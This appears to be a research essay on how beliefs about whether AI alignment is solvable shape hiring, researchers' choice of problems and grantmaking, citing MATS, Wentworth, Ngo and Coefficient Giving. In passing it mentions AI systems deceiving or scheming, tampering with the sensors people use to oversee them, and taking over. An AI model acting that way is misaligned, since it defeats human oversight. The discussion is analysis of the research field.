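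*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, government and technology, and many wanted jobs in policy or operations rather than research. The reasons they gave included concern about catastrophe, a wish to put their experience to good use, and a sense of responsibility, which parenthood had strengthened for some. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Layoffs elsewhere had made other experienced people available.

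None of these motives is a belief that the problem is solvable. But people are unlikely to give up a good salary without thinking their work might help, and the interviewees may have considered that belief too obvious to mention.

Their reasons for stopping are more informative. Seven said they could no longer keep investing in the move. Some were short of money, and some were unsure whether it was worth trying at all. One spoke of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Another candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Those who were unsure whether it was worth trying were unsure they could get a job. This is low expectancy in Eccles's sense, and it has little to do with whether alignment can be solved.

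*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes one attempt to move into the field. Its author, a philosophy graduate working as a software developer in Canada, first became frightened in 2019, when GPT-2, an early language model, came out. By 2023 the author was "extremely fed up with feeling helpless" and decided to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other, which seemed important, neglected and tractable. After a master's degree and a government internship, the author applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to many outside organisations. The author got no interviews and gave up a year after the internship.

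Here a belief about tractability did influence the decision to enter, though the belief was about policy work, not alignment research. It does not appear to have influenced the decision to leave. The author still saw a clear need for the work, but blamed a shortage of jobs and a lack of hard policy experience. The author was also embarrassed to have assumed that there would be jobs wherever there was a need.

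### Too few places

Another explanation is that a shortage of jobs and mentors limits entry, so newcomers' beliefs hardly matter. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of the applicants had applied before, so some people evidently try again after a rejection.

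In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what held their organisations back. In technical work, the main shortage was of senior people who can supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little guidance and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. This explains how leaders in the field can complain of a talent shortage while hundreds of people compete for one job.

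*80,000 Hours' Survey results (2025)* is more encouraging. It tells readers that they don't need ten years' experience or niche skills to contribute, and that the 80,000 Hours job board lists more than 300 roles in AI safety. Both accounts may be accurate, since there can be many vacancies but far more applicants. But 80,000 Hours was writing to people it hoped would apply. AI may also make entry harder, which is more worrying for those readers. Employers told MATS that within two to five years they expect to need fewer juniors to carry out experiments, and more people with the judgement to direct AI systems and check their work.

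A survey of former MATS participants in the third quarter of 2025 also suggests that getting hired is a large part of the difficulty. Thirty-two respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The last three benefits help mainly by persuading an employer.

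When training places are scarce, pessimism about alignment could reduce entry more by discouraging mentors than by discouraging applicants. If half of the 2,200 applicants to MATS decided that alignment was hopeless and didn't apply, there would still be about nine applicants for every place. The programme would still take 120 people, though it might miss some of the best candidates. If 10 of its roughly 100 mentors quit for the same reason, but no applicants were put off, it would lose about 12 places, because it takes 1.2 participants per mentor.

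The shortage of mentors therefore makes beliefs less important for people who need to be offered a place than for those who can start on their own. If a professor with a permanent post decides that alignment is tractable, she can start working on it and take on students, so her beliefs could be the main thing keeping her out of the field. Jobs limit entry this year, but beliefs may have helped determine how many jobs there are, since that number depends on what funders believe and the number of mentors depends on who chose the field five or ten years ago.

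Experienced researchers, whom the field most needs, may be harder to persuade. In AI Impacts' 2022 data, researchers with five years' experience or less were more worried about advanced AI than more experienced ones, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, although Gates found no clear effect of age in the interviews. Arkose tried to recruit experienced people directly but closed for lack of funding. It had applied to all the major funders, and it is unclear whether they doubted its results, its cost or the whole approach.

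### The people who were put off

Surveys of applicants, like surveys of people already in the field, miss anyone who gave up earlier because the problem looked too hard. Practical obstacles will therefore seem to explain nearly every decision to stay out.

Surveys of former trainees have the same weakness at a later stage. In every recent cohort that MATS analysed, at least 83% of respondents reported working at an AI safety organisation, but alumni who had lost interest were less likely to reply. In 2024, *MATS alumni impact analysis* had responses from 46% of alumni, of whom 78% were doing alignment work. If all the alumni who didn't reply had left the field, the true figure would be 36%. If they had all stayed, it would be 90%. Even if we knew the true figure, we wouldn't know whether people left out of despair, out of optimism or because they couldn't find a job.

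A perfect response rate wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose 1,000 students at each of two universities hear a talk about alignment. At the first, 20 students want to work on it, all of them apply, and 10 get jobs. At the second, 40 want to work on it, but 20 decide that the problem is hopeless and go into finance. The other 20 apply, and 10 get jobs. A researcher who interviewed every applicant would hear the same hopes and the same complaints about the job market at both universities, and couldn't tell that pessimism had driven away half of the interested students at the second.

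## How researchers choose which alignment problems to work on

People who get a job in the field still have to choose a problem, and their beliefs about tractability can affect that choice even if those beliefs had little to do with getting the job. A researcher can be pessimistic about alignment as a whole and still think a year's work would solve one part of it. She can also end up working on that part without deciding that it is the best use of her time.

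Sociologists have studied how scientists in other fields choose problems. In *Constructing "Do-able" Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), Joan Fujimura argued that scientists make a problem do-able by fitting together an experiment that works, a laboratory with the people and equipment to run it, and funders and colleagues who want the result. Fujimura called this "alignment", a use of the word unrelated to AI alignment. A biologist might know which experiment to run and still drop the problem because nobody will pay for it.

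Fujimura (1988) then described a package that combined the oncogene theory of cancer with recombinant DNA techniques for testing it. A laboratory that adopted the package got both a question and a way to answer it.

Some alignment problems come with ready-made tools and methods. A researcher who wants to work on sparse coding can download an open model, adapt published code and write the kind of paper that reviewers already know how to judge. If she wants to study what it means for a system to have a goal, she must first work out what would count as an answer, and then explain to a funder what she will have produced in six months. Sparse coding is more tractable partly because other people have already worked on it. Another topic may look hopeless today only because nobody took it up a few years ago.

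### How a field can drift without anyone changing their mind

John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, thinks most of the field has drifted towards the wrong problems. His *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares researchers to the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Wentworth assumes that researchers are doing this, without trying to prove it, and tries to explain why.

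He imagines two new researchers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned even when people can't check it. Bob works on debate, in which models argue with each other and a person judges which one is right.

1. After a few months, Alice understands why ELK is hard but has nothing to show for it. Bob has some small but tangible results.
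2. Alice realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another area. If she doesn't, she may burn out or lose her funding.
3. Bob feels that he is making progress, and his funders agree, so he carries on.
4. It is easy to see that Bob has produced something and very hard to measure whether it helps humanity survive. Funding and morale therefore follow output.
5. Repeated across the field, this leaves most people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

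How easily a problem yields publishable results could have a large effect on how many researchers keep working on it. Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and 50 an easy one. Every six months, 20% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one produce something publishable, and the rest leave. After a year, two people are still working on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one, even if none of the original 100 has changed their mind about which problem is more important.

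In Wentworth's example, though, Alice learns that ELK is less tractable than she thought, at least for her, and acts on that belief. Only in the versions where she burns out or loses her grant does she leave without changing her mind. The example therefore mixes selection with deliberate choice, and it would be useful to know how many real researchers leave hard problems in each way.

AI companies may select people for their beliefs as well as their output. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another holds views that, interpreted loosely, might permit it. The company adopts a version of the second adviser's views. If it then hires people who share them, a survey of its safety staff will show a lot of optimism, even if working there changed nobody's opinion.

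Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he also sees individual newcomers turn away from hard problems. His example is Carol, who realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve ELK without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She finds reasons for this only afterwards, such as that the easier work will at least help with near-term systems. This is close to what Kim Witte's model of fear appeals predicts for people who see a threat but no remedy. But Wentworth also says that someone who is flinching from a hard problem will always find a rationalisation. That makes his claim very hard to test, because a researcher with excellent reasons for choosing an easier problem would look just like Carol.

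His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see ways to make progress where others see none. If he's right, whether a problem is tractable depends on who is working on it. Ruth might be right that she can't make progress on ELK, even though someone else could.

### Reasons to start with what is easy

Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on. Selection explains how a field might come to neglect important work, but the field might look much the same if its researchers had chosen their problems well.

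Many critics of *The Field of AI Alignment* think the field has learned most from practical work. One commenter called theoretical work on agents "a castle in the clouds". On this view, early arguments about AI risk relied on loose analogies with evolution and on simplifications such as unlimited computing power, and researchers waited too long to test their ideas on real models. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, often through crude tricks, and that progress in aligning these systems will probably come the same way.

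That history is good evidence about how to make models do things we can measure, but weaker evidence about systems that might deceive the people measuring them. Another commenter asked what grounded predictions the experimenters could make about superintelligent systems, since those systems will determine how things turn out. Theorists can't test their predictions about superintelligent systems either, which is a reason for everyone to be less confident.

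People can also stay with a hard problem for too long. One commenter guessed that this has done as much damage in alignment as streetlighting. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be wrong about something important, and a stubborn researcher could easily spend years on an irrelevant question. A later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* says that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is simply "correct prioritization by tractability".

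Alice might also have given up too soon. One critic pointed out that nobody has proved that ELK or debate can't work, and that a method can look hopeless only because people stopped at the first obstacle. This objection partly supports Wentworth's argument, because a field that rewards quick results encourages people to give up that early.

Work on today's models could also help with later ones. Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, defended this idea in a comment on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critique of practical alignment work. Marks imagines a series of AI systems, each of which must refrain from taking over and help people make the next one safe. If alignment goes this way, small improvements to the current system are valuable because that system will help build its successor. Marks also argues that researchers need to study simple methods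 before complicated ones. For example, if debate seems to work, they can't tell whether the debating helped unless they know how well the same model does with ordinary human feedback.

Marks's point about simple methods is convincing even if one doubts his larger plan. That plan depends on people noticing when one generation of AI systems is no longer safe enough to help with the next. Ngo replied that nobody has a reliable signal of how close an AI system is to taking over, so the plan could appear to work until it suddenly failed. The value of Bob's work depends largely on whether Ngo is right.

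### What specialists rate as important and tractable

If researchers choose problems because they are easy, we might expect the tractable areas to be less important. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked about importance and tractability separately in *Expert Survey*. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and 53 took part. Respondents rated areas within their own expertise from a list of 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, a field much broader than alignment.

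Raters in O'Brien and colleagues' study scored each area from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed with two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25. They excluded 29 areas with too few ratings, leaving 76.

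The table gives the three highest-ranked areas, the three lowest, and four others that bear on the dispute about easy problems.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
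| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| Embedded agency (how a system can reason about itself as part of its environment) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| Double descent and overparameterisation | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
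| Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Evaluations did very well, as they did among the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed. The lowest-ranked areas all concern the mathematics of why neural networks learn as they do. Theoretical work more closely related to alignment, such as embedded agency, ranked somewhat higher.

Areas rated as more important also tended to be rated as more tractable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the two averages across the 76 areas. Of the 17 areas that averaged at least 4 for tractability, 15 also averaged at least 4 for importance. But 40 areas averaged at least 4 for importance, so these specialists thought most of the important areas were less tractable, at least for a funder with $10 million and two years.

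Many of the important areas that scored poorly on tractability are in security, where progress may take large engineering projects. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security company Irregular, similarly finds that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest programmes of two to five years with budgets above $10 million for some of these areas, so a low tractability score can be a reason to plan a bigger project rather than give up.

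The survey includes both Alice's problem and Bob's problem. Respondents rated ELK slightly more important and slightly less tractable than debate, as Wentworth would predict. But the differences are only 0.15 and 0.25 points, from eight and ten people, so the specialists' ratings don't show as large a gap between the two problems as he suggests.

The survey can't settle the argument, partly because its definition of tractability requires measurable progress within two years. Wentworth thinks the field rewards that kind of progress too much, and work that might succeed after ten years of confusion would score badly. O'Brien and colleagues also recruited mainly people who had written well-known papers in each area, so they were less likely to invite people who had tried an area and got nowhere. And someone who likes an area may rate it highly on both questions, which would make importance and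 tractability seem more closely related than they are.

The exact ranking means little because there were so few raters; the top area's perfect importance score came from three people. O'Brien and colleagues' list of the 15 most promising areas also includes two that score below their own tractability threshold of 4, and it omits two that meet the thresholds for both importance and tractability. IAPS has since cited the survey in its recommendations for the US government's 2025 plan for AI research, so ratings like these could affect funding.

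The disagreements between raters may be more informative. Sixteen people rated how tractable it is to detect hidden abilities in models, and nearly all gave it a similar score. Twelve people rated building AI systems whose safety can be formally verified, and their tractability scores varied more than those for any other area O'Brien and colleagues single out for disagreement. If people choose problems by tractability, a verification researcher and a colleague who thinks verification is hopeless could both be choosing deliberately.

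### The case against practical work

Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the turn to practical work had a worse effect than the neglect of hard problems. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much of the work that made language models powerful and popular, and justified it as safety research.

Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. Paul Christiano and others presented it as a first step towards methods for supervising systems smarter than people. Ngo says researchers mostly never took the next step, while RLHF helped turn language models into useful assistants. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead. Ngo replies that OpenAI's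 testers preferred a model trained with RLHF to an ordinary fine-tuned one more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, another researcher, cautioned that this comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the RLHF model had been trained to please those same testers.

Anthropic's first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", argued explicitly from tractability. It said that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so", and that capable language models had removed the old excuse. Ngo objects that the researchers were inventing an assistant to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer.

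Ngo's explanation differs from Wentworth's. The researchers he describes reasoned that their work would advance alignment more than it advanced AI's abilities. Whether that is true depends on what would have happened without the work, which nobody can observe, so a researcher who wants to join a prestigious team can nearly always find an argument that doing so will help. Some people argued, for instance, that faster progress now would prevent a more sudden jump later. Ngo says they tended to assume that whatever they weren't speeding up themselves would limit progress.

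ACS, a research group in Prague, is an example of what can happen to researchers who resist the pressure Wentworth describes. Jan Kulveit, who works with the group, says that in early 2023 it discussed several ways to make language models more capable, decided not to write them up, and went on with theory. It then had trouble keeping people and getting funding. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote. This is only one case, told by someone involved, and Kulveit adds that the group's funding has increased since the start of 2026.

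Another commenter argued that companies will fix faults that customers and politicians can see, because those faults are bad for business, so an outside researcher who works on them may add little. The commenter concluded that people who can make progress on harder, less visible problems have a reason to prefer them, because those problems are more neglected.

Ngo's history is more persuasive about what researchers did than about why they did it. He admits that he can't show that their work did more harm than good, because that would require the kind of guesswork he criticises. Marks said he would probably have made the same choices as Christiano, and agreed that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he wanted someone to count the benefits too, such as models that mostly refrain from causing havoc and that write out their reasoning in words people can monitor.

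### Telling selection from choice

Suppose Ruth spends a one-year grant on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and then moves to measuring rare failures in existing models. She may have concluded that ELK is less tractable than she thought. She may still think ELK is the better problem, but have switched because her funder wouldn't renew the grant without a paper. Or she may have switched to get a job at a company that hires evaluators, and come to believe in evaluations after she got it. In all three cases, a count of papers would show one fewer person working on ELK and one more on evaluations.

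To tell these explanations apart, a training programme could ask newcomers to rate the importance and tractability of a dozen problems before they start and every six months afterwards, even if they leave. If researchers choose deliberately, their ratings should change before they switch problems. If selection is responsible, ratings should stay much the same, but people working on hard problems should leave at a higher rate. If people rationalise, their rating of a problem should rise after they start working on it. This last pattern would be hard to interpret, because people also learn most about the problem they are working on.

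In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, even a defender of MATS wanted some new researchers to have one or two years to explore without a six-month grant deadline. A funder could test the effect of this extra time by extending a random half of its six-month grants to two years. It would tell recipients only after they had chosen their problems, because they might pick harder ones if they knew beforehand. If people on hard problems mostly stayed when they had two years and mostly left when they had six months, although both groups still thought the problems equally promising, that would be strong evidence that the demand for quick output had been pushing them out. If they left even with two years, saying that they had found no way forward, they would be like the Alice who gave up of her own accord.

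Anyone trying to change what the field works on would benefit from knowing whether researchers choose problems deliberately or pick what they can finish before a deadline. If they choose deliberately, a good argument that a neglected problem is more tractable than it looks could persuade some of them to switch. If they are constrained by deadlines, many may already agree with that argument, and longer grants would do more good.

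## How funders weigh the chance of success

Longer grants would require funders who can wait two years for results that may never come. Funders can take that risk more easily than Ruth can, since she has one career and they can make hundreds of grants. But they still have to decide whether alignment is worth funding and which researchers have a decent chance of making progress. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has publicly explained many of these decisions since 2015, so we can compare what its staff believed with what they funded.

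### Grants for research the funder doubted

In 2015, when the field was tiny, Coefficient Giving published a short investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, and Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants. The problem looked important because the stakes were apparently high, and neglected because few philanthropists were paying attention, but its tractability was much less clear.

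Holden Karnofsky (2016), who then ran Open Philanthropy, wrote that tractability had long been his "biggest reservation". He had worried that AI powerful enough to transform the world might be more than 100 years away, and that methods might change so much by then that research done in 2016 would be of no use. He changed his mind partly because he had come to think there was at least a 10% chance of such AI within 20 years, in which case early research was more likely to be relevant. He had also talked to people about technical problems that researchers could start on at once, such as how to stop a system that learns from rewards from tampering with the sensor that reports them.

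Shorter timelines made alignment work seem more tractable to Karnofsky, because he had worried about starting too early. People usually think shorter timelines make alignment less likely to be solved, because researchers have less time.

He was still only moderately hopeful, but he saw "a reasonable amount of potential" and thought that was enough, given how important and neglected the problem was. Even if the research came to nothing, he thought funding it would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risk, who might be useful later. A funder who reasons like this can support a field while doubting most of the work in it.

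Open Philanthropy tested this when it considered its first grant to MIRI, announced that September. MIRI chose five recent results from its work on agent foundations. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics reviewed the work between them, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to reducing the risk. They thought the research especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's models. They compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

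MIRI had predicted that the reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much more time for discussion, whether or not its research had made progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that few people were qualified to judge it.

Staff had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but their doubts about the research led them to recommend $500,000 for one year instead. They still recommended a grant because they wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early, and because they thought their own assessment might be wrong. MIRI's unusual pessimism about how hard it would be to make AI safe also helped its case, because staff thought the field needed people looking for ways that standard approaches could fail.

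Although the grant was cautious, MIRI (2016) described it as the largest it had received so far and planned to use it, along with other donations, to double its research team again.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of one result, on how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy explains that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but that it now had a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

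One optimistic reviewer can be enough to justify a grant that all the others consider a waste of money. Suppose four reviewers are sure that some research is worthless, and a fifth thinks it has a 10% chance of producing benefits worth $1 billion. A funder who gives each opinion equal weight would estimate a 2% chance of success and an expected value of $20 million, which easily justifies a grant of $3.75 million.

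Another reason for the larger grant, besides the review, was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in the area, so it worried less that a big one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Later grants depended even less on any one person's view of the research. In 2019 a committee combined its members' judgments to set a two-year grant of $2.65 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). In 2020 MIRI received another $7.7 million. Open Philanthropy still saw the pros and cons much as before in 2019, so the size of these grants doesn't show that it had become enthusiastic about agent foundations.

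### Why funders can back long shots

Suppose a funder pays for ten projects, each with a 10% chance of working. If their successes are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will work. The funder can therefore be fairly optimistic about the whole set even while being pessimistic about each project. An individual researcher can't spread risk like this, because one person can only do one or two of the projects.

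Alignment projects may not be independent, though. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing resembling today's methods can work, in which case all ten projects fail. Otherwise, each has an independent 20% chance of success. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 45%. A funder who worries about this should look for projects that don't all depend on the same assumption.

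OpenAI gave this sort of reason for contributing $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. It wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working as AI improved, and it asked for "uncorrelated" work from outside the big companies. Its own staff concentrate on methods that need its models and computing power. OpenAI's contribution made up about a fifth of the fund and gave it no say over which projects were chosen. We can infer from the grant that OpenAI isn't certain its own approach will work, but we can infer very little about how likely it thinks success is.

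Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, described the early case for funding AI safety as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He meant a low probability that AI would turn out to matter so much, not that research would succeed, but a small chance of a very large benefit justifies a grant in either case.

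Berger thinks these bets now look prescient. Events since then support the belief that AI would become powerful and dangerous, which is different from the belief that research can make it safe. Some of the early grants did bring people into the field, as Karnofsky had hoped. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS, which had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff for its first cohort. But Berger naturally mentions the successes, and these don't show how often a funder's risky grants fail.

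### Why Coefficient Giving is spending more

The main figures on Coefficient Giving's growth come from a post on its website in September 2026 by the leader of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking. The figures for technical safety alone come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which Berger wrote in March.

| Coefficient Giving's funding | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
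| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Technical AI safety alone | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety work, slightly more than in all of 2025. One reason for the hurry is that the post's author now expects transformative AI sooner, because of rapid progress, AI systems that write software on their own, AI companies' growing revenue and personal experience with the models. The author says most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

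Berger's letter also gives a reason that, unlike this one and the expected arrival of new donors, does imply that alignment has become easier. In early 2025, he writes, the technical team saw that better AI was making experimental safety work "more tractable". A lack of money and people was now holding research back, rather than a lack of useful directions. The team published a detailed call for proposals, and its giving more than tripled, to over 200 grants.

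This is the clearest case of a belief about tractability leading Coefficient Giving to spend more on alignment. But the team's belief was only that a dollar spent on experiments would achieve more than before. Someone could agree with that and also think that humanity's chances had got worse.

Comparing growth in technical safety grants with growth in the rest of the spending gives a rough check on whether tractability mattered separately from urgency. The technical grants are probably part of the $168 million and $351 million totals. If so, the rest of the spending grew from $122 million to $194 million, a factor of 1.6, while technical safety grew by a factor of 3.4. Urgency alone wouldn't obviously explain the difference, but a belief that experiments had become more productive would. However, the technical team also introduced a faster approval process for its call for proposals, and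 Berger says the team had made a slow start before that. Either could account for some of the difference.

Biosecurity is another useful comparison, because nobody funds it out of optimism about alignment. Coefficient Giving's spending on it rose by a factor of 2.2 in 2025, almost exactly the same factor as its total spending on AI safety. Worries about AI may have contributed to that growth, but they can't explain the growth in global health funding. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective health programmes, by $825 million, to $1 billion. In November it promised $3.5 billion more for 2027 and 2028, mostly for malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the increase in giving mainly to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's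 wish to spend their money faster.

If a funder's donors want to spend faster, most of its areas will grow, so growth in any one area is poor evidence of what anyone believes about it. Malaria, for example, didn't become three or four times easier to prevent in 2026, even if funding for it grew that much. How the funder divides its money between areas is better evidence, though that also depends partly on where it can find good projects quickly.

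In March, Berger warned that giving for AI might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to create new organisations that would grow later. By September, giving was on course to nearly triple. The staff's view of how solvable alignment is seems unlikely to have changed enough in six months to explain the increase. More likely, they found more large projects. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

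Funding also depends on the stock market. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. If they spent a tenth of it each year, they would give about $37 billion a year to all causes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that money for scrutinising AI companies therefore depends on the value of those companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely their value or revenue is to fall by something like 80% within two years. One commenter passed on an AI model's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Such a fall could make alignment funding collapse even if nobody became less hopeful about the research.

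### From a belief to a grant

When a funder's staff come to think alignment is more tractable, they still have to make several decisions before a researcher gets any money. They first decide how much to spend on each area. Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to make the last dollar in every area do about the same amount of good. Under that approach, if staff raise their estimate of what a dollar achieves in alignment, they should move money there until the best remaining projects are no better than those elsewhere.

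Funders' staff can publish a call for proposals on topics they think are promising, or design a project and look for someone to run it. In both cases their own views largely determine which research gets done. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), which announces a new fund from a grantmaking group in the effective altruism movement, argues for accepting applications from anyone at any time, because applicants will suggest projects that no funder would have thought of. Applicants' beliefs matter more under that system, since a researcher with an unfashionable view of what is tractable can at least put it to the funder.

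Coefficient Giving is trying to find founders as well as fund them. *Project Tailwind* (2026), its call for new AI safety initiatives, says that the world isn't ready for transformative AI and that there are critical problems nobody owns. It adds, "You could solve one." This follows a structure Kim Witte described, in which a threat is followed by an assurance that the reader can do something about it. A funder looking for founders has a reason to sound both worried and encouraging whatever its staff think of the chance of success, so we shouldn't treat its public statements as a direct record of their beliefs.

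Reviewers judge each proposal separately. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, assessors scored every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. The project shortlisted 101 applications, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review, about one in thirteen of all applications.

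A feasibility judgment is about whether one project is tractable, so the 60 grants don't show that the reviewers were optimistic about alignment as a whole. The institute said that the scale and breadth of the applications made it optimistic about what the field could achieve. If so, some of its optimism came after it had offered the money and seen the applications, and many of the applicants may have applied simply because they needed funding.

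### The shortage of grantmakers

Funders also need staff to read proposals, and for ten years Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving, have had fewer than they wanted. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money, and that AI safety had few projects ready to fund. The larger commitment he made to the area that year was mainly of staff time. Staff time is still Coefficient Giving's main constraint.

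In spring 2026, the funder expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At $30 million each, ten hires would direct $300 million, almost as much as the funder spent on AI safety in 2025. If it hired one person fewer, the money that person would have directed would usually go unspent for another year. It extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

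A shortage of grantmakers can hide the effect of their beliefs. Suppose every grantmaker concludes that alignment is twice as tractable as they had thought. If they are already working as fast as they can, they may choose different projects, but total spending will barely change. Hiring ten more grantmakers who hold the old view would increase spending much more.

One sceptic doubted that a shortage of staff was holding up grants, since well-known organisations could use more money. He named five that he thought could each absorb another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder of AI safety, manages with temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two. Coefficient Giving replied that some organisations want money from other sources, some are waiting for someone to review them, and some could use more money well but not well enough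 to meet its standard. It added that new staff would spend most of their time on planning and finding founders, which takes far longer per dollar granted than answering applications.

The reply is reasonable, but the shortage still depends partly on what staff believe. Staff could spend the money faster by accepting less promising projects or putting less effort into new organisations. They choose not to because they think better projects exist and that they will find them through careful work. These are also beliefs about tractability, and they are more optimistic than those a funder would need to write large cheques to organisations it already knows.

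### Money that optimism and pessimism moved elsewhere

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, provides an unusually clear example of a belief changing a funding decision. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety. The plan included paying a dedicated team to develop the specialised AI abilities this would require.

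In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why it dropped that part. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably reject all the applicants, because he now expected many of the abilities to arrive "soon by default". The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

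In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised plan, Nora Ammann says the programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for checking mathematically that software and other systems are correct. It moved the money from one safety project to another because of the belief that others would do the original work without ARIA's help. That belief was about how quickly AI would improve, and Dalrymple could hold it without thinking alignment was any closer to being solved.

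The programme had hoped to help build an international consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind systems that verify its safety. Ammann writes that timely agreement now looks less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

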